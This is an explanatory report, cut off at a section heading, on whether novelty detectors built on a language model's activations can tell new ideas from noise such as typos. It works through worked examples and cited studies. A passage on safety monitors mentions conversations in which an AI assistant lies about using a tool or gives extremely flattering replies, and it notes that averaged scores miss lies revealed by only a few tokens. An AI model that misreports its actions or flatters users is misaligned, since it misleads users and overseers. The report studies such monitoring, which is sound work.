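# Can novelty detectors that read a language model's activations tell new ideas from noise?

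## What novelty and noise mean for a language model

A novelty detector for a language model is a program that turns the numbers the model computes while processing a text into a single score. A high score means that these numbers are unlike the ones the model produces on familiar text. The idea comes from image recognition. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey of the field, date the term "out-of-distribution detection" to 2017. One of their examples is a self-driving car, which should warn the driver and hand over control when it encounters an object unlike anything in its training data. People cannot read everything language models write, so the further hope for these models is that a high score would show people where to find new ideas. But typos, an unusual style or gibberish may also raise the score.

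### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The model passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer updates every token's list, partly by mixing in information from other tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a prediction of the next token. The intermediate numbers are called activations.

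*Week 1*, a lesson from a Northeastern University course, presents a language model's activations as a grid of states with a column for each token. In its example, the model completes the phrase "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". Researchers can also convert activations into predictions before the last layer. At successive layers, the same position yields "thing", "jazz", "horn" and finally "trumpet". So the activations carry information about content, and that information changes from layer to layer.

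*At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, an open model of modest size, has 32 layers and holds 4,096 numbers per token after each of them. A text of 100 tokens therefore produces about 13 million activations. (The model's parameters are a separate set of numbers, which are fixed by training and stay the same for every text.) Researchers can record every activation, but, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) puts it, "all these numbers don't add up to an explanation." Nobody can look at 13 million activations and see a new argument in them, so a detector's builders have to decide which layers and tokens to read and how to summarize the values.

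### From activations to an alarm

Suppose a newspaper wants to find letters that make a new argument about traffic in its town. It runs the traffic letters it has already printed, its reference set, through a language model and works out what the activations usually look like. It then runs each new letter through the same model and uses one of several formulas to calculate a novelty score, which measures how unusual the letter's activations are. The detector flags the letter if its score passes a threshold the newspaper has chosen. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe the same method for image classifiers, but they object that an unusual internal state is not the same as an unusual source.

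Text from the same source as the reference set counts as in-distribution, and all other text counts as out-of-distribution, or OOD. Whether a text is OOD therefore depends on the reference set. Yang and colleagues use the example of a "not-hotdog detector", for which a steak is as much an anomaly as a cat. If the reference set were widened to all food, the steak would be normal.

An example with ten letters shows how researchers grade such a score. Five letters make a new argument and five make a familiar one, and the score ranks them from 10 (highest) to 1. The new letters rank 10, 9, 7, 6 and 3, and the familiar ones rank 8, 5, 4, 2 and 1. With the threshold at 6, the detector flags four of the five new letters, a recall of 80%, and one of the five familiar letters, a false positive rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 3 raises recall to 100%, but the detector then flags three of the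 five familiar letters, a false positive rate of 60%.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the fraction of pairs, each made of one new letter and one familiar letter, in which the new letter scores higher. Here there are 25 pairs. The new letters at 10 and 9 each outscore all five familiar letters, those at 7 and 6 each outscore four, and the one at 3 outscores two. That makes 20 pairs out of 25, an AUROC of 0.80. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. A value below 0.5 means that familiar letters tend to score higher than new ones.

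An AUROC measures how well a detector separates two groups, so the choice of comparison group can make a detector look better than it is. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, tested a method for recognizing sentences from a model's training data. On famous lines, the method reached 0.83 against lightly edited versions of those lines and 0.94 against newly written prose in a different register.

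### Changes of form and changes of content

A surface shift changes a text's form but not its meaning. For example, "The city should raise parking fees to cut traffic downtown" might become "teh city shuold raise parkin fees 2 cut trafic downtown". Papers also call this covariate shift or background shift. A semantic shift changes what the text is about, as in "The clinic should raise vaccine doses to cut fevers overnight", which keeps nearly the same grammar, length and tone as the original sentence.

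Yang and colleagues state the difference in terms of probability, with *X* as the input and *Y* as its category. Under a surface shift, the distribution of inputs, *P(X)*, changes while the categories stay the same. Under a semantic shift, *P(Y)* changes, and *P(X)* changes with it. A detector that responds to any change in *X* will therefore respond to both shifts, and its score alone will not show which one occurred.

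Whether a shift counts as "semantic" also depends on the task. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) treats the move from film reviews to book reviews as a background shift, because the program's task is to sort praise from complaint and the words of praise stay roughly the same. The same move is a semantic shift if the task is to identify what a text is about. The paper gives a clearer example of a semantic shift, in which a chatbot for booking flights receives a request for meal vouchers. It also notes that real texts often shift in both ways at once.

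*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic shift and surface shift as independent axes, so an input can be far from the training data on one and close to it on the other. Both shifts are matters of degree. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compare the problem to the puzzle of how many grains one can take from a heap before it stops being a heap. They point to benchmarks that count an "African bush elephant" as novel for a model trained on the "African elephant". Instead of giving test images a yes-or-no label, they sort them into eight levels of semantic shift and eight of surface shift.

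A semantic shift doesn't necessarily introduce a new idea. The sentence about vaccines is far in meaning from a newspaper's letters on traffic, but it contains no idea that would be new to a nurse. Conversely, "Charge each car for its empty seats, and neighbors will share rides" stays on the subject and uses ordinary words, yet it may make an argument that no earlier letter made. In this report, conceptual novelty means a meaningful idea, argument or strategy that is absent from a stated body of earlier material. Noise is variation without new content, such as typos, odd formatting or random characters.

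### New to the detector, new to the model, new to experts

A detector's builder can easily check whether a text is new to the detector by searching the reference set. This is also the least interesting kind of novelty, since even an ordinary soup recipe is new to a detector built on letters about traffic.

It is much harder to establish whether a text is new to the model, meaning absent from everything the model trained on, because developers seldom publish their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual rating of AI companies' transparency, lists training data among the subjects on which they are most opaque. It also found that the average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year.

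Open training data would not settle whether a text is new to a model, because a search for exact wording misses the same content in other words. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that a model trained on a near-duplicate of a text has in effect trained on the text itself, so definitions that require an exact match are brittle. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) defines membership in the training data by shared word sequences, and finds that models can complete a text verbatim even when that definition counts it as absent.

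Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much such a search can miss. They searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for items that pose the same task as a benchmark question in different words, or that supply the insight needed to solve it. They found at least one for 76% of the problems in CodeForces and for every problem in MBPP, two collections of programming exercises. The CodeForces figure is probably too low, because they searched only 1% of the pretraining text, along with all of the data from later training, and checked only the 100 closest matches to each problem in each dataset. The best of the standard filters that developers use to remove test questions from training data caught 6.5% of these duplicates, so anyone relying on the filters would have declared most of the problems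 new to the model.

Training makes text easier to predict, but how easily a model predicts a sentence is usually weak evidence of whether the sentence was in its training data. Nik Khah checked this with two families of open models, OLMo-2 and Pythia, and an index that counts the exact copies of any sentence in each family's data. He ran the same sentence through a model from each family and tested whether the model whose family had more copies predicted it more easily. The relation was in the expected direction but very weak. For models of about 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation was −0.08, where −1 would be a perfect relation and 0 none. Above roughly a thousand copies the signal becomes strong, but those sentences are famous lines that are common in both collections, so the test cannot separate the effect of exposure from that of fame. A failed attempt to make a model recite a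 text is also weak evidence that the text was absent from its training data, because, as *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* points out, models do not memorize everything they train on.

Suresh and colleagues worked around the problem by training a small model from scratch on simple stories generated by GPT-4, which they expected to contain no typos, and then introducing typos. A misspelled word is therefore new to that model. However, the model has only 25 million parameters, and nobody can keep typos out of the training data for a model trained on much of the web.

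That leaves novelty to human experts, which is what most people mean by a new idea. Experts get this wrong too. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan describe asking the model about a kind of error-correcting code they had wondered about for years. After several faulty attempts, it gave an elegant proof of one half of the answer. They found the other half themselves and thought the result was new. Then they learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had posted the same result nearly three years earlier, and that the model's proof was exactly his. The proof was new to two specialists, though very likely not new to the model. A detector would have classified it as new or old depending on what was in its reference set.

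Something similar happened on a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI proof for Problem 333 on Christmas morning in 2025, believing that no human had solved it. Within hours, another user pointed to a 1977 paper in which Erdős himself had solved it. For Problem 728, which GPT-5.2 Pro solved days later, nobody could find earlier work. The evidence that a result is new to experts is usually a search like this that finds nothing. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* calls such a search a "soft certificate". It can miss earlier work, as with Problem 1043, whose solution had been in print since 1961 in a side comment between two theorems that even the published review of the paper overlooked.

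One clear case of novelty came in May 2026, when an OpenAI model refuted a 1946 conjecture, also by Erdős, about distances between points in a plane. It used tools from algebraic number theory that, according to Quanta Magazine, no one had successfully applied to the problem before. The combination was new, but a reference set that covered both fields well would have contained both the tools and the problem.

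### Two questions in one

Yang and colleagues note that "novel" usually implies something interesting as well as unknown. Strictly speaking, novelty detection looks for material worth learning from, while anomaly detection tends to treat what it finds as error or fraud. Researchers often use the two names interchangeably, which hides the fact that a useful detector has two jobs. It has to separate the unfamiliar from the familiar, and then pick out what is meaningful within the unfamiliar.

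A detector that separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones may not be able to tell different kinds of unfamiliar input apart. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) observe that some unusual inputs are corrupted data to throw away and others are chances to learn. They ran several standard detectors on images and found that the scores separated familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones well but overlapped heavily between different kinds of unfamiliar picture.

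In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) asked Polish language models about athletes, cities, writers and musicians that were famous, real but obscure, or invented with plausible Polish names. A score based on the concentration of the models' activations separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00, and famous names from obscure ones with an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00. These results show that the score can tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones, but not whether it can tell obscure real names from invented ones, since both are unfamiliar.

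For the newspaper and its archive of letters, an ideal detector would treat four inputs as follows.

| Input | Example | Familiar content? | Meaningful? | Flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar argument | Higher parking fees would cut traffic downtown. | Yes | Yes | No |
| Familiar argument full of typos | Hgiher parkin fes wuold cut trafic dwontown. | Yes | Yes | No |
| New argument in plain prose | Charge each car for its empty seats, and neighbors will share rides. | No | Yes | Yes |
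| Random string | xq7 vvlo pf3 mmzt 0rk | No | No | No |

A score that responded only to spelling would rank the random string and the typos above both well-written letters. Its AUROC would be a perfect 1.0 on a test that compared random strings with familiar arguments, but 0 on one that compared new arguments in plain prose with misspelled old ones.

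## How activations are turned into a novelty score

Detectors differ in which activations they record, what they calculate from the reference set, and how they score a new text. These choices can change which of two texts gets the higher novelty score.

### From a text to a point

Reading a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B reduces the 13 million activations of a 100-token text to about 410,000. Most detectors shrink this further, to one list of 4,096 numbers for the whole text. The builder can average the tokens' lists,

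$$\bar z=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t,$$

where $z_t$ is the list for token $t$ and $T$ is the number of tokens, or keep only the last token's list. In most models that generate text, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. The last token is therefore the only one whose activations can reflect the whole text.

A list of 4,096 numbers marks a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, just as two numbers mark a point on a map. The newspaper's archive of traffic letters forms a cloud of points in this space. A new letter is another point, which may fall inside or outside the cloud.

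### Mahalanobis distance

The simplest score would be the straight-line distance from the center of the cloud. But the cloud is usually much wider in some directions than in others, so the same step can be ordinary in one direction and extreme in another. Mahalanobis distance, which dates from 1936, measures each step against the cloud's own width in that direction. The builder calculates the reference set's mean $\mu$ and its covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a table of how much each activation varies and which activations vary together. The distance of a new point $x$ is then

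$$d(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}.$$

Many papers drop the square root, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, rewrite the squared distance as a sum over separate directions:

$$d(x)^2=\sum_i \frac{l_i^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

Here $l_i$ is how far the point lies from the mean along direction $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the reference set along that direction.

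Suppose the newspaper's model had only two activations per text, one that tracked topic and one that tracked format. The archive has its mean at (0, 0), with a variance of 9 along the topic axis and 0.25 along the format axis. A letter on a new topic lands at (4, 0), and its distance is √(16/9), or 1.33. A letter in an odd format lands at (0, 1.5), and its distance is √(2.25/0.25), or 3. The format letter ranks higher even though its straight-line distance from the mean is only 1.5, compared with 4 for the topic letter. The newspaper prints letters on many topics but nearly always in the same format, so a small change of format is rarer than a large change of topic.

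In a real model, no direction is labeled "topic" or "format", so the newspaper can't just drop the format axis. The calculation also needs plenty of reference text, because with 4,096 activations per text, $\Sigma$ has no inverse unless the archive holds at least 4,097 letters. A simpler version keeps each activation's own variance and ignores the correlations. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) uses this version as a baseline in its study of software that looks for security flaws in code. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (2026) applies it to language models.

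### Subtracting a background

Thousands of uninformative directions can hide the differences along a few informative ones. Ren and colleagues tested whether Mahalanobis distance could use the activations of an image classifier trained on 100 categories to pick out pictures from 10 others. The unfamiliar pictures stood out only along the 120 directions in which the reference set varied most. The remaining directions didn't distinguish them from reference pictures but still made up a large part of the sum, and the AUROC was only 0.75.

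Their remedy, relative Mahalanobis distance, uses two kinds of fit. One gives each category in the reference set its own mean, and the other treats the whole reference set as a single background cloud. The score is the difference between the squared distances,

$$\mathrm{RMD}_k(x)=d_k(x)^2-d_0(x)^2,$$

where $d_k$ is the distance to category $k$ and $d_0$ the distance to the background. The detector uses the smallest difference over all the categories. If the newspaper sorted its letters by topic, and every topic had the same spread of formats, the odd format would add 9 to both terms and cancel out.

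On the pictures, the subtraction raised the AUROC to 0.81. It helped more when BERT, an early language model, had to pick out requests beyond a chatbot's scope, raising the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.92. After the researchers trained BERT further on the chatbot's own categories, the AUROC reached 0.98 with or without the subtraction. Ren and colleagues suspect that this training removes most of the uninformative directions, which would leave little for the subtraction to remove.

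Ordinary text isn't already sorted into categories. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) therefore adapts the idea to language models by comparing how well an input fits the reference text with how well it fits a background collection. To use this method, the newspaper would have to choose a background collection as well as its reference text.

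Anthropic had tried another version on its own models a few months earlier, as a way to reject strange or harmful requests. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), its researchers fitted the mean and covariance to requests from a dataset of helpful conversations, and then checked whether harmful requests scored higher. From the squared distance with the full covariance matrix they subtracted the squared distance with the variances alone:

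$$\mathrm{score}(x)=(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)-(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma_{\mathrm{diag}}^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

The best AUROC was about 0.85, from the middle layers of a 52-billion-parameter model, and the fit used no harmful examples. The score responds to unusual combinations of activations, so an extreme value raises it only when other activations do not change with that value in the usual way. In the two-axis example, every letter would score 0, because the axes are uncorrelated and the two terms are equal.

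A vector's length can also distort the distance. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that length was a strong confounder in image models and corrected for it by normalizing the vectors before fitting anything.

### Nearest-neighbor distance

Mahalanobis distance treats the reference set as one cloud around one center. If half the newspaper's letters are about parking and half about buses, the center may lie in the gap between two clouds. A letter at that center would score 0 even though it resembled nothing in the archive.

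A nearest-neighbor detector avoids the problem by keeping every reference point. In the version from *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022), developed on images, the builder scales each vector to length 1 and stores it. For a new input, the detector measures the distance to every stored vector, sorts the distances, and reports the $k$-th smallest:

$$s(x)=\lVert \hat z-\hat z_{(k)}\rVert,$$

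where $\hat z$ is the new input's scaled vector and $\hat z_{(k)}$ is its $k$-th closest reference vector. With $k=1$, a single freak letter in the archive is enough to make a similar one look familiar. A larger $k$ requires a group of similar letters.

The builder can also use the reference set to choose the threshold. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes a procedure that finds each reference item's distance to its own $k$-th neighbor and sorts those distances from smallest to largest. With 1,000 letters and a target false positive rate of 5%, the threshold is the 950th distance.

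*Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* averages over all $k$ neighbors instead of taking the last one, and tries eight values of $k$ from 1 to 100. It uses cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. The paper uses neighbors because its data falls into many separate groups, by type of flaw and by software project, as a newspaper's archive probably does too.

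Using nearest neighbors does not solve the problem with formats. Suppose the cloud in the two-axis example is bell-shaped, and the builder skips the scaling to length 1. Letters are then about 37 times as dense around the topic letter at (4, 0) as around the format letter at (0, 1.5). In a large archive, the format letter's $k$-th neighbor would therefore be about six times as far away as the topic letter's.

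### The energy score of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that rewrites activations as a short list of active "features", many of which correspond to something a person can name. For the activations $x$ of one token it computes

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b),\qquad \hat x=Dz.$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so $z$ is a list of feature strengths, and $\hat x$ is the SAE's reconstruction of $x$ from them. Training penalizes both the reconstruction error and the total strength of the features, so that most features stay at zero for any one token. For Llama 3.1 8B, Suresh and colleagues used a ready-made SAE that turns the 4,096 activations at layer 19 into 65,536 possible features.

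They reason that an unfamiliar input will be hard to rebuild, or will activate many features that are usually silent, or both. Their energy score adds the two signs together:

$$F(x)=\frac{\lVert x-D z\rVert^2}{s}+\sum_i z_i\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

Here $s$ is the median rebuilding error on the SAE's training data, and $p_i$ is the share of that data on which feature $i$ was active. A token with the median error gets 1 from the first term. The second term weights each active feature by its strength and rarity, although Suresh and colleagues present it as a count of active features. A feature active on 1% of the training data adds 4.6 times its strength, one active on half of it adds nothing, and one active on 90% subtracts 2.2 times its strength. At a strength of 2, the 1% feature adds about as much as a rebuilding error nine times the median. A text's energy is the average over its tokens.

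The threshold is the mean energy of the training texts plus some number of standard deviations. A threshold two standard deviations above the mean wrongly flagged 2.3% of clean stories and caught nearly all of those with typos in 80% of the words.

This detector's reference set is the SAE's training data. If a newspaper used the Llama SAE without recalculating $s$ and $p_i$ on its own archive, it would measure how much a letter differs from ordinary chatbot conversations. Suresh and colleagues excluded SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active for every token, because the number of active features is part of what the detector measures.

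Energy and Mahalanobis distance can rank the same texts very differently. On a mixture of clean stories and stories with typos in 20% of the words, the two scores were almost uncorrelated (−0.07). With typos in 80% of the words, the correlation rose to 0.66. So when texts are only mildly unusual, the choice of formula may determine which ones a person gets to read.

### How widely the activity spreads

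Brzezinka measures how concentrated the activations are within a single text, without comparing them to a reference set. The hypothesis is that recalling something familiar activates a few units strongly, while an unfamiliar name produces weaker activity across many units. These units are in the feed-forward block, the part of each layer that processes each token separately. Brzezinka reads them at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes its answer. Reading them at the last token of the name separated the groups slightly better, but a rare string of letters can produce odd activations there whether or not the name is familiar.

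If $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, its share of the total activity is

$$p_i=\frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}.$$

The inverse participation ratio (IPR) and the entropy $S$ summarize these shares:

$$\mathrm{IPR}=\sum_i p_i^2,\qquad S=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i.$$

If one of four units has all the activity, the IPR is 1 and the entropy is 0. If all four are equally active, the IPR is 0.25 and the entropy is 1.39. Dividing 1 by the IPR gives the effective number of active units, which is 1 in the first case and 4 in the second. A few units in language models have enormous activations regardless of the text, so Brzezinka first caps the largest 1% of values at the 99th percentile.

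These formulas can be computed without labels, but using them as a detector requires labels to establish whether high or low scores mean "unfamiliar". Brzezinka reports either the AUROC or 1 minus the AUROC, whichever is larger, so a score that ranked every pair backward would count as perfect. Someone with no labeled examples would have to trust the hypothesis about the direction.

*Useful Features, Backward Scores* had to settle the same question for a score that measures spread across tokens instead of units. At layer $\ell$, the spread is the average distance of the tokens' vectors from their mean:

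$$D_\ell=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_\ell^{(t)}-\bar h_\ell\rVert.$$

The full score combines this with how much the average vector of the tokens that receive the most attention shifts from one layer to the next. The score's inventors take high values to indicate a trustworthy answer, so the paper flips the sign to turn it into a novelty score.

### Perplexity, which needs only the outputs

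A model's predictions offer a score that requires no access to its activations. For a text of $L$ tokens, the average surprise is

$$-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log p(y_l\mid y_{<l}),$$

where $p(y_l\mid y_{<l})$ is the probability the model gave to token $y_l$ after reading the tokens before it. Perplexity is $e$ raised to this power. If the model gave three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as though it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

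Plain perplexity has no specific reference set because it reflects everything the model trained on. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) supplied one by fine-tuning a model to predict safe conversations.

Whether activations improve on perplexity depends on the task. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (*AP-OOD*, 2026) trained a model to summarize BBC articles, then gave it texts from four other sources. Perplexity detected the unfamiliar texts with an average AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.86 for the Mahalanobis distance of the model's activations for the same summaries. In English-to-French translation, the two methods were nearly equal, with perplexity at 0.72 and Mahalanobis distance at 0.71. Their explanation is that an article has many good summaries, so the model is unsure of the next word even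 when the article is familiar, while a sentence has far fewer good translations.

### What averaging over tokens hides

Averaging activations across a text reduces the effect of a new passage to its share of the tokens. Suppose 20 tokens of a 400-token letter make a new argument that lies 4 units from the archive's mean on the topic axis, and the rest of the letter lies at the mean. The letter's average moves by only 0.2 units, a Mahalanobis distance of 0.07. An odd format that runs through the whole letter keeps its full distance of 3. Averaging therefore makes the score more sensitive to peculiarities of the whole text, such as its style, than to a single new idea in a conventional letter.

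Perplexity has the same weakness because it is an average. Feng and colleagues found that it worked well on extremely flattering replies, where many words were surprising, but poorly on conversations in which an AI assistant lied about using a tool, because only a few tokens revealed the lie.

Averaging over tokens can erase the difference between familiar and unfamiliar texts. Hofmann and colleagues built a toy case in which each familiar text has two tokens, one near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), and each unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so no detector that reads only the average can tell them apart.

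Their alternative, attention pooling, replaces the plain average with a weighted one:

$$\bar z=\sum_t a_t z_t,\qquad a_t=\frac{e^{\beta\, w\cdot z_t}}{\sum_u e^{\beta\, w\cdot z_u}}.$$

The vector $w$ determines which tokens count most, and $\beta$ sets how much more they count. The detector learns many such vectors from the reference set. For each one, it pools the new text's tokens, pools all the reference tokens in the same way, and squares the difference between the two results along $w$. The novelty score is the sum of these squares. When $\beta=0$, every token counts equally, and if there are also as many vectors as activations per token, the method reduces to ordinary Mahalanobis distance. In the toy case, a slightly modified version learns a $w$ close to one of the familiar token positions. Every familiar text has a token there and no unfamiliar text does, so the detector separates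 the two perfectly.

Attention pooling reached an average AUROC of 0.99 on the activations of the BBC summarizer's input, compared with 0.88 for Mahalanobis distance. The gain was largest for news from CNN and the Daily Mail, where the AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.97. The improvement on translation was smaller, from 0.71 to 0.75. These are strong results for recognizing a text's source, but articles from CNN and the BBC differ in house style as well as subject, so the test does not establish which difference the method detected.

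Reading only the last token avoids averaging and takes less computation, but how well it works seems to depend on how the model was trained. Feng and colleagues added Mahalanobis distance to a guard model, a classifier trained to label conversations safe or unsafe. They tested it on eight sets of unsafe conversations, seven of which showed kinds of misbehavior that were not in its training. The guard model alone caught 38.8% of the conversations in each set on average. Adding a distance based on its averaged activations raised this to 39.3%, and using its last token instead raised it to 44.8%. With activations from the original model, before it was trained as a guard, the last token gave only 39.4%. Feng and colleagues think the guard model's last token was more informative because the model had learned to base its classification on that token.

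### Which layer to read

Researchers do not agree on the best layer to read. Anthropic got its best results from the middle of its large models, while Feng and colleagues read the final layer of theirs. Suresh and colleagues recommend choosing the layer with separate validation data. In their small eight-layer model, the choice hardly mattered. Agreement on which texts to flag was between 0.87 and 0.98 for every pair of layers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, the test was easy because 80% of the words had typos.

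The dispersion measures depended heavily on the layer. At layer 22 of the smallest model Brzezinka tested, entropy separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of about 0.94. When the cut-off for large activations moved from the 99th to the 95th percentile, the AUROC at that layer fell to 0.51, close to chance. Another layer still reached 0.91, but a user would have needed labeled names to identify that layer.

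Trying every layer and keeping the best also inflates the result. To measure this effect, Brzezinka shuffled the labels thousands of times and searched for the best layer after each shuffle. The best layer's AUROC exceeded roughly 0.70 in one shuffle out of 20, so 0.70 is a fairer threshold than 0.5. The real results were well above that. When Brzezinka chose the layer on half of the names and tested it on the other half, the average AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.97.

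### What the reference set contains

Adding a few examples to the reference set can change which inputs score as unusual. When Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the guard model with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of them. After they added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference set, it flagged 7.6% and still caught as much misbehavior as before.

The two-axis example shows how so few additions can have such an effect. Suppose the newspaper adds 20 letters to an archive of 980, and the new letters cover the usual mix of topics but have a very odd layout, at 10 on the format axis. The variance along that axis jumps from 0.25 to about 2.2. The letter at (0, 1.5) now has a distance of 0.9 instead of 3, while the new topic at (4, 0) stays at about 1.3 and so ranks higher. But the detector is now less sensitive to anything unusual along the format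 axis, including letters the newspaper would have wanted to read.

### Labeled probes and label-free scores

A builder who has examples of what to look for can train a probe, a simple classifier on the activations. It usually learns one weight per activation and adds up the weighted values. Brzezinka's probes separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, slightly better than the dispersion measures. When Anthropic's researchers gave their detector ten examples of harmful requests, its AUROC on a model with 52 billion parameters rose from about 0.85 to 0.94. With the same ten examples, it reached 0.86 on a model with only 13 million parameters, about the same as on the larger model without them.

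A probe could also fix the ranking in the two-axis example. If the newspaper trained one to separate letters at (4, 0) from the rest of its archive, the probe would put its weight on the topic axis and ignore format. But a letter at (−4, 0), just as far from the archive in the opposite direction, would then get the lowest score, whereas Mahalanobis distance gives both letters 1.33. Hofmann and colleagues similarly warn that detectors trained with sample outliers may learn a boundary that doesn't suit later outliers. The newspaper would face this problem with an argument nobody anticipated, because it would have no labeled examples of one.

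## Theoretical limits on detecting novelty by distance or likelihood

Without labeled examples, the newspaper has to rely on a distance score or on perplexity. A distance score works only if new content lies far from the reference set, and perplexity works only if a good model of familiar text gives new content a low probability. Researchers have tested these assumptions mainly on images, and both can fail even when the model is good. Random noise is also always far from the reference set and improbable, so both methods mark it as new.

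### Features the model never learned

A distance score measures how unusual an input's activations are. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it labeled with 95% accuracy, and then gave it pictures of dogs. The dogs' activations overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. The training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. If the activations don't contain that information, no formula applied to them can recover it.

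To find out how much information was missing in larger networks, Li and colleagues built an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on the activations produced by both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. A real detector can't be trained on the unfamiliar ones in advance. They tested the oracle on four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Even the oracle made many mistakes on the harder sets of unfamiliar pictures. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is a little too strong, since a classifier that can draw curved boundaries might do better.

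### Too many directions

Uninformative directions can also hide information that the activations do contain, as Ren and colleagues found. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar pictures to help select 32 to 256 directions, then calculated Mahalanobis distance using only those directions. The AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. For two of the four networks, this closed nearly all the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

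The best directions depend on what the detector is meant to find. Directions chosen to reveal objects from new categories made the detector worse at recognizing textures and at recognizing plants and animals. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which uses only the reference set, improved those two networks little or made them worse.

A more accurate description of the reference set can make detection worse. Li and colleagues started with the measured covariance of the ImageNet activations and gradually replaced it with one that treats every direction alike. Detection of unfamiliar pictures steadily improved as they did this, even though the fit to familiar ones steadily worsened. Straight-line distance also ranks the new topic above the odd format in the two-axis newspaper example.

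They explain the conflict with a one-dimensional example. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centered at 0, and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve of the same width centered at 2. A detector that knows the true center scores each input by its distance from 0 and gets an AUROC of about 0.86. If the builder moves the assumed center far to the left, the detector models the familiar inputs very badly, but its score now rises steadily from left to right and the AUROC reaches 0.92, the best possible. If the unfamiliar inputs had been centered at −2, the same detector's AUROC would have been 0.08. The best way to score inputs depends on where the unfamiliar ones lie, and the reference set doesn't contain that information.

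### From image classifiers to language models

The argument about missing features is weaker for language models. A classifier that separates cats from trucks can ignore most of what is in a picture. A language model learns to predict the next token in text on nearly every subject, so almost any regularity in wording or meaning can improve its predictions. It is therefore much more likely to have features that distinguish one argument from another, even though nobody trained it to distinguish them.

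The closest comparison in the work of Li and colleagues is DINOv2, a large vision model trained without labels on internet-scale data. Its features were better than those of the smaller networks, but the oracle still had an error of more than 5% on objects from new categories, and practical detectors did worse. Some other networks improved abruptly when they had already been trained on the collection that the "unfamiliar" pictures came from. Those pictures were new to the reference set but not to the network, as is usually the case when a language model reads an argument about traffic.

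Their only test on language is inconclusive. It measured uncertainty rather than distance, using the answers of BART, a language model trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar sentence pairs, the detectors missed about 95% of pairs drawn from image captions, the same rate as random guessing, and 83% to 88% of pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia. But the caption pairs involve the same task with the same three answers, so there was no particular reason to expect BART to be uncertain about them.

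The argument about irrelevant directions applies even more strongly to language models. Broad training gives a language model features for recognizing a new argument, but also features for spelling, tone, layout and language. A detector without labels has no basis for choosing which of these to ignore. Narrow training may remove some of the irrelevant directions, as Ren and colleagues suspected with BERT, but it could also remove those needed to recognize a new argument.

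### Unfamiliar pictures that score as likelier

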